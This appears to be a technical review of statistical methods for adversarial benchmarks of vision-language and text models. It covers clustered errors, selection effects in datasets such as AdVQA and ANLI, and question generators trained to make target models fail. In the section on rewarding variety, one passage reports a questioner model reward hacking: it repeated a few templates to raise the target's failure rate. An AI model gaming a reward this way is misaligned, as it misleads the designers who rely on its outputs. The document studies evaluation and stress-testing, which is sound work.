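Suppose a model fails 20% of 2,400 questions, and the questions are independent. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,400), or 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 18.4% to 21.6%.

But if the questions come from 100 images with 24 questions each, they are not independent. A dark or cluttered photograph makes many of its questions harder at once. Statisticians express the cost as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows:

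design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per image. The within-image correlation, ρ, is 0 if results for the same image are no more alike than results for different images, and 1 if a model gets either all of an image's questions right or all of them wrong. With m = 24 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 3.3 times that of independent questions, so the standard error is 1.8 times as large and the interval widens to about 17.1%–22.9%. The 2,400 questions give the same precision as about 727 independent ones. If they were spread over 400 images, with six questions each, they would give the same precision as 1,600.

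The value of 0.1 is only an assumption, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 between math problems made from the same template and 0.037 between programming tasks from the same software project. With 24 questions per group, those values would give design effects of 18 and 1.9. The math figure is for success rates averaged over 16 attempts, and the correlation is lower for single answers because they contain more random variation. Neither figure comes from questions about images, so testers have to estimate ρ from their own results. The formula is also approximate, and on the math problems it underestimated the growth in the standard error by 13% to 21% because it ignores the effect of drawing a large part of a small pool.

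Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. These add a term to the usual variance for every pair of results from the same group, so the tester does not have to choose a value for ρ. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test.

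Ratios such as lift, kappa and the transfer ratio have no equally simple formula, but resampling by image, known as a cluster bootstrap, works for all of them. From 100 images, the tester draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each image drawn, the tester includes all its questions, from both generators, and every model's marks on them. The tester recalculates the measure on this new sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Duan and colleagues did this with 100 source images and 10,000 resamples when they compared their methods. Drawing single questions instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

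Resampling needs a fair number of images to give reliable intervals. When Qiu drew 100 math problems from only 10 templates and resampled by template, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time. With programming tasks from two projects, they did so 53% of the time. A tester with ten photographs and hundreds of questions about each would also get intervals that miss the true score too often.

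In the example with C and D, suppose each rate comes from 24 questions on each of 100 images and ρ is 0.1. If the errors in the rates are independent, C's gain is 12 ± 3.7 points and D's is 6 ± 5.1. C's transfer ratio of 0.50 has an interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so we can conclude that some of the gain transfers to C, but not whether more or less than half does.

### Comparing models on the same questions

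When two models answer the same questions, the tester should analyze the difference on each question rather than treat the two failure rates as separate surveys. The difference is zero on any question that both models fail or both get right. In the first invented table, A fails 30% and B fails 20%. If the questions are independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 1.9 points when the rates are treated separately and 1.6 points when they are paired. The paired error is smaller because the models' failures overlap. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions, and also gives a version for questions that come in groups.

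Two generators write different questions, so a tester can pair their results by image but not by question. For a panel with several held-out models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to any number of models.

A model may also answer the same question differently on another try. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer per question then cuts the total variance by a third, and further answers can bring the total cut to at most two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers,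 because that changes the model under test and can increase the variance between questions.

The choice of questions adds uncertainty if an office wants to know how B would do on new questions from the generator, but not if it only wants to know how B does on one fixed set. In its guidance, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalized accuracy and asks evaluators to state which one they mean. The underlying report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses statistical models that also estimate the difficulty of each question and split the variance by source.

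None of these intervals covers errors that all the questions share. Another judge, or another wording of its instructions, could shift every mark in the same direction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for such choices, and that the problem gets worse as the data grow. A second generator trained in the same way from a different random start might also transfer better or worse. Measuring that variation requires training several generators, because resampling the images does not measure it.

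| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional failure rate | How often B fails the questions that A failed | It is high for any weak model, and changes if A and B swap places |
| Lift | How much more often B fails those questions than questions in general | Difficulty alone can raise it, and a weak B cannot score high |
| Cohen's kappa | How far the two models' right and wrong marks agree beyond chance | Difficulty alone can raise it, and unequal failure rates hold it down |
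| Excess over equally hard questions | How much of the link remains after allowing for difficulty | It depends on which models supply the difficulty scores |
| Generator gain | How much harder training made the generator's new questions for one model | Different images, question types or rubrics can imitate it |
| Transfer ratio | How large a held-out model's gain is relative to the target's | It is erratic when the target's gain is small, and hides the size of both gains |

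## Questions kept because one model failed them

Researchers have often collected questions that one model fails and then tested other models on them. AdVQA, from 2021, is the fullest example with images. Its models are old, and they chose their answers from a fixed list instead of writing them freely. But Sheng and colleagues also trained a second copy of the model used to select the questions, from a different random start, and tested it on the same questions. Comparing the two copies makes it possible to estimate how much of the first copy's low score is specific to that copy.

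### AdVQA and the selection effect

Crowd workers tried to find questions that MoViE+MCAN, the winner of a 2020 competition in answering questions about images, would get wrong. They asked it about each photograph until it gave a wrong answer or had answered at least ten questions correctly. Two other workers checked that the question was valid and the model's answer was wrong, and a third settled disagreements. Ten people then wrote reference answers. Finding a question that passed took about five tries and four minutes on average.

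The workers wrote 75,669 questions. They claimed that 33,074 (43.7% of the total) had fooled the model, and the checkers confirmed 28,522 (37.7% of the total). Only the confirmed questions went into the dataset, and 23,399 of them form the test set. The table gives accuracy on that set and on VQA v2, a standard dataset whose questions people wrote without testing them on a model.

| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
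|---|---|---|
| MoViE+MCAN, the target | 73.56% | 10.33% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained with another seed | 71.36% | 26.64% |
| UNITER-Large | 73.57% | 26.94% |
| VisualBERT | 70.37% | 28.70% |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66% | 33.52% |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.47% | 26.90% |
| People | 80.78% | 91.18% |

The target model scores 10.33% even though it failed every question during collection. When Sheng and colleagues reran it on a subset where all the annotators agreed, it got only about 0.1% right, so most of its score probably comes from questions with more than one accepted answer.

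The selection effect is the extra failure rate a model shows on questions that testers kept because that model failed them. Here the target fails 89.7% of the test set and the second copy fails 73.4%. The copy is slightly worse on VQA v2, so its lower failure rate here doesn't come from greater ability, and the 16-point gap is a rough estimate of the selection effect. Testers didn't use the copy to choose the questions, but it still fails them far more often than it fails questions in VQA v2, where its failure rate is 29%.

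The effect is large enough to make a ranking misleading. The target model nearly ties for first on VQA v2 but comes last on AdVQA, behind even a model given the image without the question, which scores 10.85%.

Chance alone can produce such an effect. Suppose someone trains many copies of a model with different seeds, and let q be the probability that a new copy fails a given question. If a tester keeps only the questions that one copy failed, another copy will on average fail this share of them:

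share failed by another copy = E[q²] / E[q]

E is the average over all the questions the tester tried. In an invented example, the tester tries 1,000 questions. Every copy of the model fails 200 of them, each copy has a one-in-four chance of failing each of another 400, and no copy fails the last 400. The target fails the first 200 and about 100 of the uncertain ones, so the tester keeps about 300. A second copy fails the same 200 but only about 25 of the other 100, or about 75% of the questions kept. The target fails 100% because the tester kept only questions it failed, so the selection effect is about 25 points even though the two copies are equally good.

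In AdVQA, the workers could also learn how the target model tended to answer and word their questions accordingly. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers had overfitted to that copy of the model to some extent, but the scores can't distinguish this from chance.

Sheng and colleagues also offer a rival explanation for the 16-point gap. They chose the best checkpoint of every other model by its score on AdVQA's validation questions, but they could not do this for the target, because it had to exist before the questions did. This may have given the other models an unfair advantage, though probably a small one. When they trained two models on the validation questions, the models' test scores rose by only 4.4 and 5.5 points. Choosing among checkpoints should help less than that, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

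### How much of the rest do models share?

Most of the other multimodal models scored between 25% and 29%. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the questions mostly expose general weaknesses in the methods of the time. The scores fit that view, but they are too low to support much of a conclusion about causes. Always giving the most common answer for the type of question ("no", "2" or "unanswerable") scores 27.39%, and BERT does about as well without seeing the picture. The second copy of the target scored 52.7% on yes/no questions, all of which the target had answered wrongly. The copy therefore repeated a little under half of the target's mistakes, while random guessing would be expected to repeat half.

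The figures also can't show whether the target's architecture has weaknesses of its own, because so many models score near chance. The second copy did no worse than several models with quite different designs, but those models scored so low that it could hardly have done much worse.

Some of the shared failure came from limited answer lists rather than from vision. A standard list of the time contained the answers to only 77.2% of the validation questions, so a model restricted to it would fail nearly a quarter of them however well it processed the image. Current VLMs don't have this limit, so the 73% would probably overstate how often an AdVQA question that makes one of them fail also makes another fail.

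The published scores also don't cover the roughly 47,000 questions left out of the dataset, so nobody can calculate the lift. VQA v2 is an imperfect substitute for those questions because different people wrote its questions under different instructions.

### Retraining the target in text

Experiments with text models test the selection effect more cleanly. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues had people write questions about short passages to make three models fail in turn: BiDAF, which has an older design, then BERT and RoBERTa, which are stronger and share a newer design. For each model, they collected 12,000 questions that it had answered wrongly.

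They then retrained each target ten times on the same data, changing only the random start and the order of the training examples. On the test questions, the originals had matched none of the reference answers exactly. The new copies matched an average of 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa, so they still failed more than 80% of the questions. This supports the first explanation of the AdVQA gap, because the copies improved without different training data.

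Bartolo and colleagues also tested all three kinds of model on each set of questions. The scores below are exact matches by new copies trained only on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test. These scores come from separate training runs, which is why BERT's score on its own questions is higher than 18.9%.

| Test questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 56.7% | 74.8% | 73.2% | – |
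| Written against BiDAF | 11.6% | 46.4% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| Written against BERT | 8.6% | 24.4% | 31.3% | 63.9% |
| Written against RoBERTa | 8.3% | 17.3% | 16.1% | 58.7% |

All the models did much worse on every adversarial set than on ordinary questions. But BERT and RoBERTa, the two stronger models, did far better on the questions written against BiDAF, the weakest, than on those written against them. BiDAF did slightly worse on the questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against it. A buyer who wants a hard test for a strong VLM would therefore do better with questions that another strong model failed.

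The three sets also share something that a model can learn. Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on questions written against it and scored its answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on ordinary questions and 39.9 after training on an equal number of questions written against BiDAF. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised the score only slightly more, to 41.0. If each set had consisted of one model's quirks, training on the BiDAF questions should have helped RoBERTa much less.

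One remedy for the selection effect is to use several copies of the target model. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tried this in building the ANLI dataset. Writers saw a passage and wrote a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open, trying to make the model choose the wrong one of the three. Random guessing gets a third right. The first round targeted a single BERT model, which scored 0% on the resulting test set, while RoBERTa scored 47.6% after training on the same ordinary data.

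For the next two rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa with different seeds and picked one at random each time a writer submitted a statement. These models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the questions collected against them. Each copy had helped select some of the questions, so selection still lowered these scores to some extent. But a RoBERTa that had trained on less data and played no part in the selection scored 25.4% and 22.1%, and BERT scored about 29% on both sets. All of these scores are below chance, which is a third, so the models tended toward the same wrong answers. This supports Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the writers had found weaknesses of this class of model and not just of one copy.

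Transfer can also run in only one direction for reasons other than one model being stronger. For *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), trivia enthusiasts wrote quiz questions to defeat either a search engine, which matches words in the question to stored text, or a neural network. The questions aimed at the search engine also hurt the neural models. In the first round, the accuracy of one neural model that no writer had targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. The questions aimed at the neural network left the search engine's accuracy almost unchanged.

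The writers saw which words the target was relying on, and Wallace and colleagues let them submit questions that didn't fool it. The difference therefore came largely from how the writers worded the questions, not from strict selection. Evidently, a second model can share the first's weaknesses even when the first doesn't share the second's, which is a reason to test transfer in both directions.

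### Filtering with 18 different models

Changing the target while keeping everything else the same shows how much the choice matters. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, did this with 18 text models and four existing datasets. Their filter, AFLite, is less direct than simply keeping the questions a model got wrong:

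1. Train the adversary, as they call the model that guides the filter, on a small part of the data, and record its internal representation of every question.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to answer from those representations, each on a different random sample.
3. Discard the questions that at least 75% of the classifiers get right, and repeat until few new ones drop out.

Separately trained versions of all 18 models scored lower on the remaining questions the stronger the adversary was. On MNLI, a set of three-way questions like those in ANLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%.

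A model also tended to do worse when the filter used its own pretrained base, the general-purpose model from which both the adversary and the tested version started. Nearly all the models dropped several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. The tested versions were not the copies that guided the filter, so chance errors in one copy can't explain the drop. AFLite also averages over many classifiers, and Phang and colleagues repeated the whole process with three seeds, so the drop should mainly reflect weaknesses that come with the base. An office that tests a VLM on questions filtered with a closely related model should therefore expect it to look worse than it is.

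The ranking of the other models also changed with the adversary. Some of that change is noise, because the MNLI scores all fell between 35% and 45%, where a few questions can move a model several places. The filter also disproportionately kept questions on which people disagreed about the answer, a known source of false failures. Annotators agreed with the chosen label 88.5% of the time across the whole MNLI validation set, but only 73.2% of the time on the questions that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary.

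Phang and colleagues also tested their 18 models on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, the dataset from *Beat the AI*. About half scored no better than chance on ANLI's first round. On the next two rounds, most scored at chance, except the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model. RoBERTa-large, the kind of model the questions in those rounds targeted, scored markedly below chance. On AdversarialQA, almost every model matched more than 10% of the answers exactly and scored above 20 on F1. Scores were generally lower on questions written against stronger models. Only two of the 18 models had been targets in these datasets, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how much human-written questions penalize the target. They advise against using the target's score to measure how hard such questions are.

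### Image pairs that one encoder confuses

A search can also target one part of a VLM. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) targeted CLIP, an image encoder that many open VLMs used at the time. The paper searched for pairs of images that look different but that CLIP represents almost identically. To find them automatically, it used a second encoder, DINOv2, trained on images without text. A pair qualified if the cosine similarity of its two representations (1 when they point in the same direction) was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

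People then looked at the pairs and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Every VLM tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25% on the pairs, and GPT-4V trailed people by more than 50 points.

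No VLM's answers influenced the choice of images, so the low scores contain no selection effect like AdVQA's. The search did, however, target an encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14. In a related test, ten CLIP-type encoders had to match pairs of images with short descriptions. The two versions of ViT-L-14 from OpenAI came last, with 19.3% and 20.0%. An encoder of the same size from another developer scored 23.7%, and the best scored 39.3%. OpenAI's two were also the oldest of the ten, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The other encoders also failed most of the pairs.

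Part of the evidence linking CLIP's failures to those of the VLMs is a correlation. *Eyes Wide Shut?* sorts the questions into nine visual patterns, such as counting, orientation and viewpoint. Across these patterns, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs built on CLIP, each correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. But nine patterns are a small sample, and some may be hard for any system. A comparison with similar questions about image pairs that CLIP tells apart would have been more convincing.

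Mixing DINOv2's features into LLaVA raised its MMVP score, which is stronger evidence that the encoder caused some of the failures. However, LLaVA became worse at following instructions when DINOv2 supplied a large share of the features.

In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave the MMVP questions to 11 VLMs from 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 64.2% on pairs, ranging from 39.7% for Grok 4 to 84.2% for Llama 3.2 90B. They averaged 80.3% on single questions, well below the 95.7% that people had scored. The hardest patterns were the relative position of objects (52.3% of pairs correct), counting (56.1%) and orientation (56.7%), and the easiest was whether a particular feature was present (80.3%).

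Newer VLMs can handle many of the pairs that CLIP confuses, but some kinds of question remain difficult for models from several companies. Differences between models within a single category are less reliable, because a category can have very few pairs. Of the nine viewpoint pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 got eight right (88.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4 got one (11.1%). GPT-4 graded all the answers, which Basappa and colleagues acknowledge may have skewed the results. MMVP has also been public since January 2024, so some of the newer models may have seen its questions in training.

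### Screening against several models, and what happens later

*Humanity's Last Exam* screened each question with several models, which made it less dependent on any one of them. Questions with images, about 14% of the final set, had to get past GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text questions also had to get past o1-mini and o1-preview. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions got past the models, and expert review reduced these to a public set of 2,500.

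On the finished set, the four multimodal models used for screening scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Two models not used for screening scored in the same range, Grok 2 at 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at 6.6%. On the text questions alone, DeepSeek-R1, which was also not used for screening, scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%. Screening therefore seems to have introduced little bias against particular models, although scores this close to zero could hide one. Only o3-mini scored noticeably higher, with 13.4% on the text questions. Its advantage was largest in mathematics, so it may have been better at that subject.

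o1's score of 8.0% partly reflects another form of the selection effect. The model had already failed every exact-answer question in the set once, but its answers vary between attempts, so it got a few right when asked again. *Humanity's Last Exam* keeps these questions and warns against reading much into small changes near zero. A target's score can therefore rise on a second attempt without any change in the model.

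Leading models soon made larger gains, rising 30 percentage points in a single year according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The best score on the full set in early 2025 was o1's 8.0%, without tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

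The older adversarial questions also became less difficult for a newer model. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa matched 59.8% of the answers to the questions written against BiDAF, close to the 62.6% that people matched. Bartolo and colleagues warn that questions written against a weak model can become outdated.

A newer model's higher score shows that many of the questions no longer transfer to it. Claude Fable 5.2 fails about 26% of a set on which every screening model failed more than 90%. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were not used in the screening, also failed almost all of the questions, so the original failures were not necessarily quirks of the screening models. Nearly every model can share a weakness that the best models no longer have a year later.

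It also matters why a newer model scores higher. It may know more or reason better, or it may have looked up answers or seen published questions in training. *Humanity's Last Exam* holds back a private set of questions to check whether a model has seen the published ones. To find out whether a VLM has overcome the particular weaknesses that a search found, a tester could give the old and new models a second set of questions of the same kind, chosen without using any model's answers. If the new model improves by the same amount on both sets, it has probably improved in general. A much larger improvement on the adversarial set would suggest that its developers fixed those weaknesses, that it trained on the questions, or that the old model's score was low because of the selection effect. Replacing the old model with another that had no part in the search would remove the selection effect.

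Questions that a newer model still fails need checking before they count as lasting weaknesses, because the answer key may be wrong. In a final audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers were wrong and Claude Fable 5.2 failed every one of the affected questions, those questions would account for about 60% of its remaining failures. The true share is probably lower, since experts can be mistaken too, but it will tend to grow as models make fewer real errors.

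## Question generators trained against one model

When a trained generator writes new questions, testers can keep every valid one, regardless of how any model answers it. This avoids the selection effect that lowered the target model's score in AdVQA. But the target model still influences the questions, because the generator was trained using that model's mistakes.

### How FuzzingRL trains its generator

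Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many varied inputs until one breaks it. Xu and colleagues apply the idea to questions. They list 24 abilities to test, such as counting, and eight question styles, which makes 192 combinations. To test whether a model can count cars, for example, a tester can ask how many there are, whether there are more than five, or how many there would be if others arrived.

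The generator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the target is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family. (The numbers give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.) The generator first learns the required format from example questions. Each round of adversarial training then has five steps:

1. The generator writes several questions about the same image and the same ability.
2. The target answers them.
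3. GPT-4o, with people for the doubtful cases, labels each result 1 (wrong), 0 (right) or −1 (unanswerable).
4. The question with the highest label becomes the preferred one, and the question with the lowest label becomes the rejected one.
5. An update to the generator's parameters makes the preferred question more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose the image shows a kitchen shelf and the ability is counting. The target correctly counts the mugs on the shelf (0), gives a wrong number when asked how many would remain without the two on the left (1), and guesses when asked how many are inside a closed cupboard (−1). The update favors the second question over the third and ignores the first. Without the cupboard question, it would favor the second over the first. The pairs therefore teach the generator to write questions that are both answerable and hard. If all the questions get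 the same label, the generator learns nothing from them.

Both questions in a pair are about the same image and ability, so an unclear photograph cannot make one look better than the other. The questions differ in style and wording, so the generator mostly learns from those differences.

The update itself uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is an average over many pairs of

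loss = −log σ(β·Δ) + λ·KL

Δ = [log π(q⁺) − log π(q⁻)] − [log π_ref(q⁺) − log π_ref(q⁻)]

In this formula, q⁺ is the preferred question and q⁻ is the rejected one. The generator being trained gives a question probability π, and a frozen reference copy gives it probability π_ref. Δ measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred question. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given shift counts.

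When the generator is identical to the reference copy, Δ is 0 and the first term of the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred question ten times as likely relative to the rejected one, Δ rises to 2.3 and, with β at 1, the term falls to 0.10. Further shifts on that pair lower the term only slightly, so the pairs whose odds still favor the rejected question have the most effect on the next update. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the generator's probabilities as a whole have moved from those of the reference copy.

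The generator's loss uses only the target model's answers. Over four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generator's questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%, a drop of about 21 points.

### Results on five other models

Xu and colleagues then had the final generator write one question per ability about each photograph in a new set. They put the same questions to five VLMs other than the target, and people judged the answers.

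| Held-out model | Accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.86% | 16.14% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 78.71% | 21.29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.78% | 26.22% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 69.58% | 30.42% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 67.45% | 32.55% |

People answered every question correctly, so the models' failures aren't due to unanswerable questions. All five models fail less often than the target, and their order looks like a ranking by general ability. Qwen3-VL-32B, the target's closest relative, is in the middle. If the generator had mainly learned weaknesses of the Qwen family, one might expect this model to fail most often, although it is newer than the target and may just be better.

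Showing generator transfer requires comparing these figures with a baseline. Xu and colleagues describe two, the base generator without adversarial training and the same generator with the question styles added to its prompt. They write that accuracy was lower on the trained generator's questions than on either baseline's. But the table gives only the accuracies on the trained generator's questions, so readers cannot work out how much lower they were for any of the five models.

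The transfer estimates vary widely with the assumed baseline failure rate. If LLaVA-OneVision failed 10% of the baseline questions, its gain was about 23 points and the effect of training transferred in full. If it failed 25%, its gain was under 8 points, roughly a third of the target's. GPT-4o's gain was at most 16 points, a transfer ratio of 0.77, which assumes it failed none of the baseline questions. A baseline failure rate of 10% would lower the ratio to 0.29.

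The number of test photographs appears only as "N", so readers cannot calculate error bars. Small gaps, such as the two points between Llama and LLaVA-OneVision, could be noise.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence in a chart that tracks the failure rates of three held-out models as the generator is trained. The rates climb for about four rounds, then level off or fall. The curves include a baseline, the generator before adversarial training, and they support the claim that some of what the generator learned applies to other models.

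Xu and colleagues also describe the kinds of question that the generator came to rely on. Models changed their answer when "closer to you" became "closer to the camera", and tended to answer yes to yes/no questions whatever the picture showed. They made mistakes when questions added conditions, and their counts became unreliable above five objects. Many VLMs could plausibly share these weaknesses. The paper illustrates several types of failure with answers from more than one model, but examples chosen for display can't show how common each type is in each model.

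### Two failure rates for GPT-4o

The tables that do compare generators have a different problem, which is that their failure rate for GPT-4o conflicts with the one in the table of held-out models. Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4o answered the questions in the comparison tables, where it fails 34.47% of the trained generator's questions. In the held-out table, it fails 16.14% of the questions from the same generator. A different sample of photographs is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

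The figure of 34.47% is also exactly the failure rate of the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, after four rounds. The comparison tables give 6.71% for questions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 14.67% for questions it wrote with the styles in its prompt, and both figures appear elsewhere in the paper as failure rates of the target. Three matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The most likely explanation is that the target model answered the questions in these tables and that the name GPT-4o is a mistake. The table of held-out models then makes sense as it stands. The trained generator wrote harder questions than GPT-4o, Llama and the 72B Qwen model, but it would also have been the only one of them trained against the model that answered.

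On that reading, most of the target's failures came from adversarial training. After learning from examples alone, the 7B generator made the target fail 13.42% of the time, about as often as the 72B model did with the styles in its prompt. Adversarial training added another 21 points. Most of that increase remained without the styles in the prompt, when the trained generator still made the target fail 31.26% of the time.

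The other possibility is that GPT-4o did fail 34.47% of the questions and that the same figures appear under the target's name by mistake. The comparison tables would then be strong evidence of transfer, because GPT-4o failed only 6.71% of the 72B model's questions. But the 16.14% would have no explanation. Until Xu and colleagues clear this up, the comparison tables are not reliable evidence about a held-out model. The remaining evidence is the chart, which shows that failure rates on other models rose, and the held-out table, which gives final failure rates for five of those models but not their initial rates.

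### Rewarding variety as well as failure

A generator can also raise the target's failure rate by finding one trick and repeating it. FuzzingRL limits this by asking for one question on each ability, and it reports that 91.5% of the questions about an image were distinct. That figure accounts only for duplicates within an image, so a generator that used the same template for every photograph could still score well.

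The reward that Jain and colleagues give their questioner is larger for questions that differ from earlier ones, in two respects. The first is meaning. A language model turns each question into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest question about the same image that the target has already failed. The second is wording:

wording score = 1 / (1 + number of stored questions with the same opening)

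A question's opening is its first two tokens, such as "How many". The 100th question with that opening scores 0.01, while the first to open with "Does the" scores 1.

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same image with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four outputs earn −1, 0, 0 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.57, 0.17, 0.17 and 1.22. The two questions that the target answered correctly become slightly more likely, because the invalid question's −1 brings the average below 0. Early in training, the questioner can therefore improve just by writing valid questions. GRPO also caps the size of each update and, like FuzzingRL, penalizes drift from a reference copy.

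In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was both the questioner and the target, with 1,000 photographs from COCO. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in that training, judged the final questions and answers. The target failed 47.58% of the trained questioner's valid questions, compared with 32.20% before training and 39.89% for the best method without reinforcement learning. (The conclusion of the paper gives 126 and 109 as numbers of failures, a rise of 16%. In the results tables, these are the numbers of distinct skills that the questions covered, so the 16% says nothing about how much more often the target failed.)

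Removing parts of the reward shows what each contributes.

| Reward | Target's failure rate | Valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.58% | 83.44% | 0.53 | 126 |
| No wording term | 56.54% | 87.18% | 0.19 | 118 |
| No wording or meaning term | 66.70% | 89.67% | 0.16 | 108 |
| No penalty for invalid questions | 47.47% | 75.82% | 0.56 | 123 |

Without the two variety terms, the questioner settled on a few templates, such as questions that begin "How many", and kept returning to weaknesses it had already found, even though the failure rate rose by 19 points and more of the questions were valid. Jain and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Basing the wording score on only the first token had much the same result, with a failure rate of 63.98%, because the questioner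 could satisfy it by swapping "What" for "How".

A narrow set of questions may still work on models other than the target. Many VLMs miscount, so a questioner that asks only for counts might make other models fail very often, though a tester would learn little from it. A questioner with a wide range of questions could also rely on quirks of the target for every one of them. The variety terms discourage repetition, but only answers from other models could show whether they also improve transfer.

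### The same method on each new model

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with two questioners and three targets, and compared reinforcement learning with expert iteration. Expert iteration trains the questioner for five rounds on its own questions that the target failed. The table shows the target's failure rate on valid questions.

| Questioner | Training | Target: Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Target: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Target: Qwen3-VL-8B |
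|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reinforcement learning | 47.58% | 44.55% | 29.37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Expert iteration | 38.36% | 28.73% | 23.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning | 51.33% | 54.25% | 38.97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Expert iteration | 40.69% | 31.46% | 26.76% |

The questioner in this table must have been trained afresh against each of the three target models, so the table doesn't show how one questioner's questions transfer between them. For the 3B questioner with reinforcement learning, the diversity score for meaning is 64.96 with the first target, 48.23 with the second and 59.88 with the third, and the questions cover 126, 103 and 116 skills. Both measures describe the questions, not the answers, so a single finished questioner would have produced nearly the same values each time. The gap of 17 points is too large to come from chance differences between samples.

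The table therefore shows that the method works when rerun, but not what would happen if the questioner trained on the 3B model wrote questions for the 8B model. Testing that would take little compute because the trained questioners already exist. Each trained questioner and its untrained version would write one set of questions apiece, and all three target models would answer both sets.

In these figures, a larger questioner finds more failures in every target, and reinforcement learning produces the largest relative increase for the strongest target (from 29.37% to 38.97%, or about a third). Jain and colleagues also conclude that failure rates drop consistently as the target gets larger, but this holds in only three of the four rows. In the fourth, the 7B questioner finds more failures in the 7B target than in the 3B one. That questioner started from the same model as the 7B target, so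 it may have had some advantage in finding the model's weaknesses, but one reversal is weak evidence for that.

### Skills that stay hard and skills that do not

Repeatedly finding the same weaknesses in separate searches against different models is indirect evidence that the models share them. Jain and colleagues used language models to sort the questions by the skills they require, then compared the three targets' failure rates on each skill. These are some of the results for the 3B questioner.

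| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Logo recognition | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Fine-grained difference detection | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Adjacency relations | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Recognizing user interfaces | 56.6% | 60.9% | 23.5% |

Questions about signs and logos stay hard for all three models, while the 8B model fails far fewer of the questions about small differences or about which objects are next to each other. Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that greater capacity fixes the last two kinds of failure but not the failures on signs and logos.

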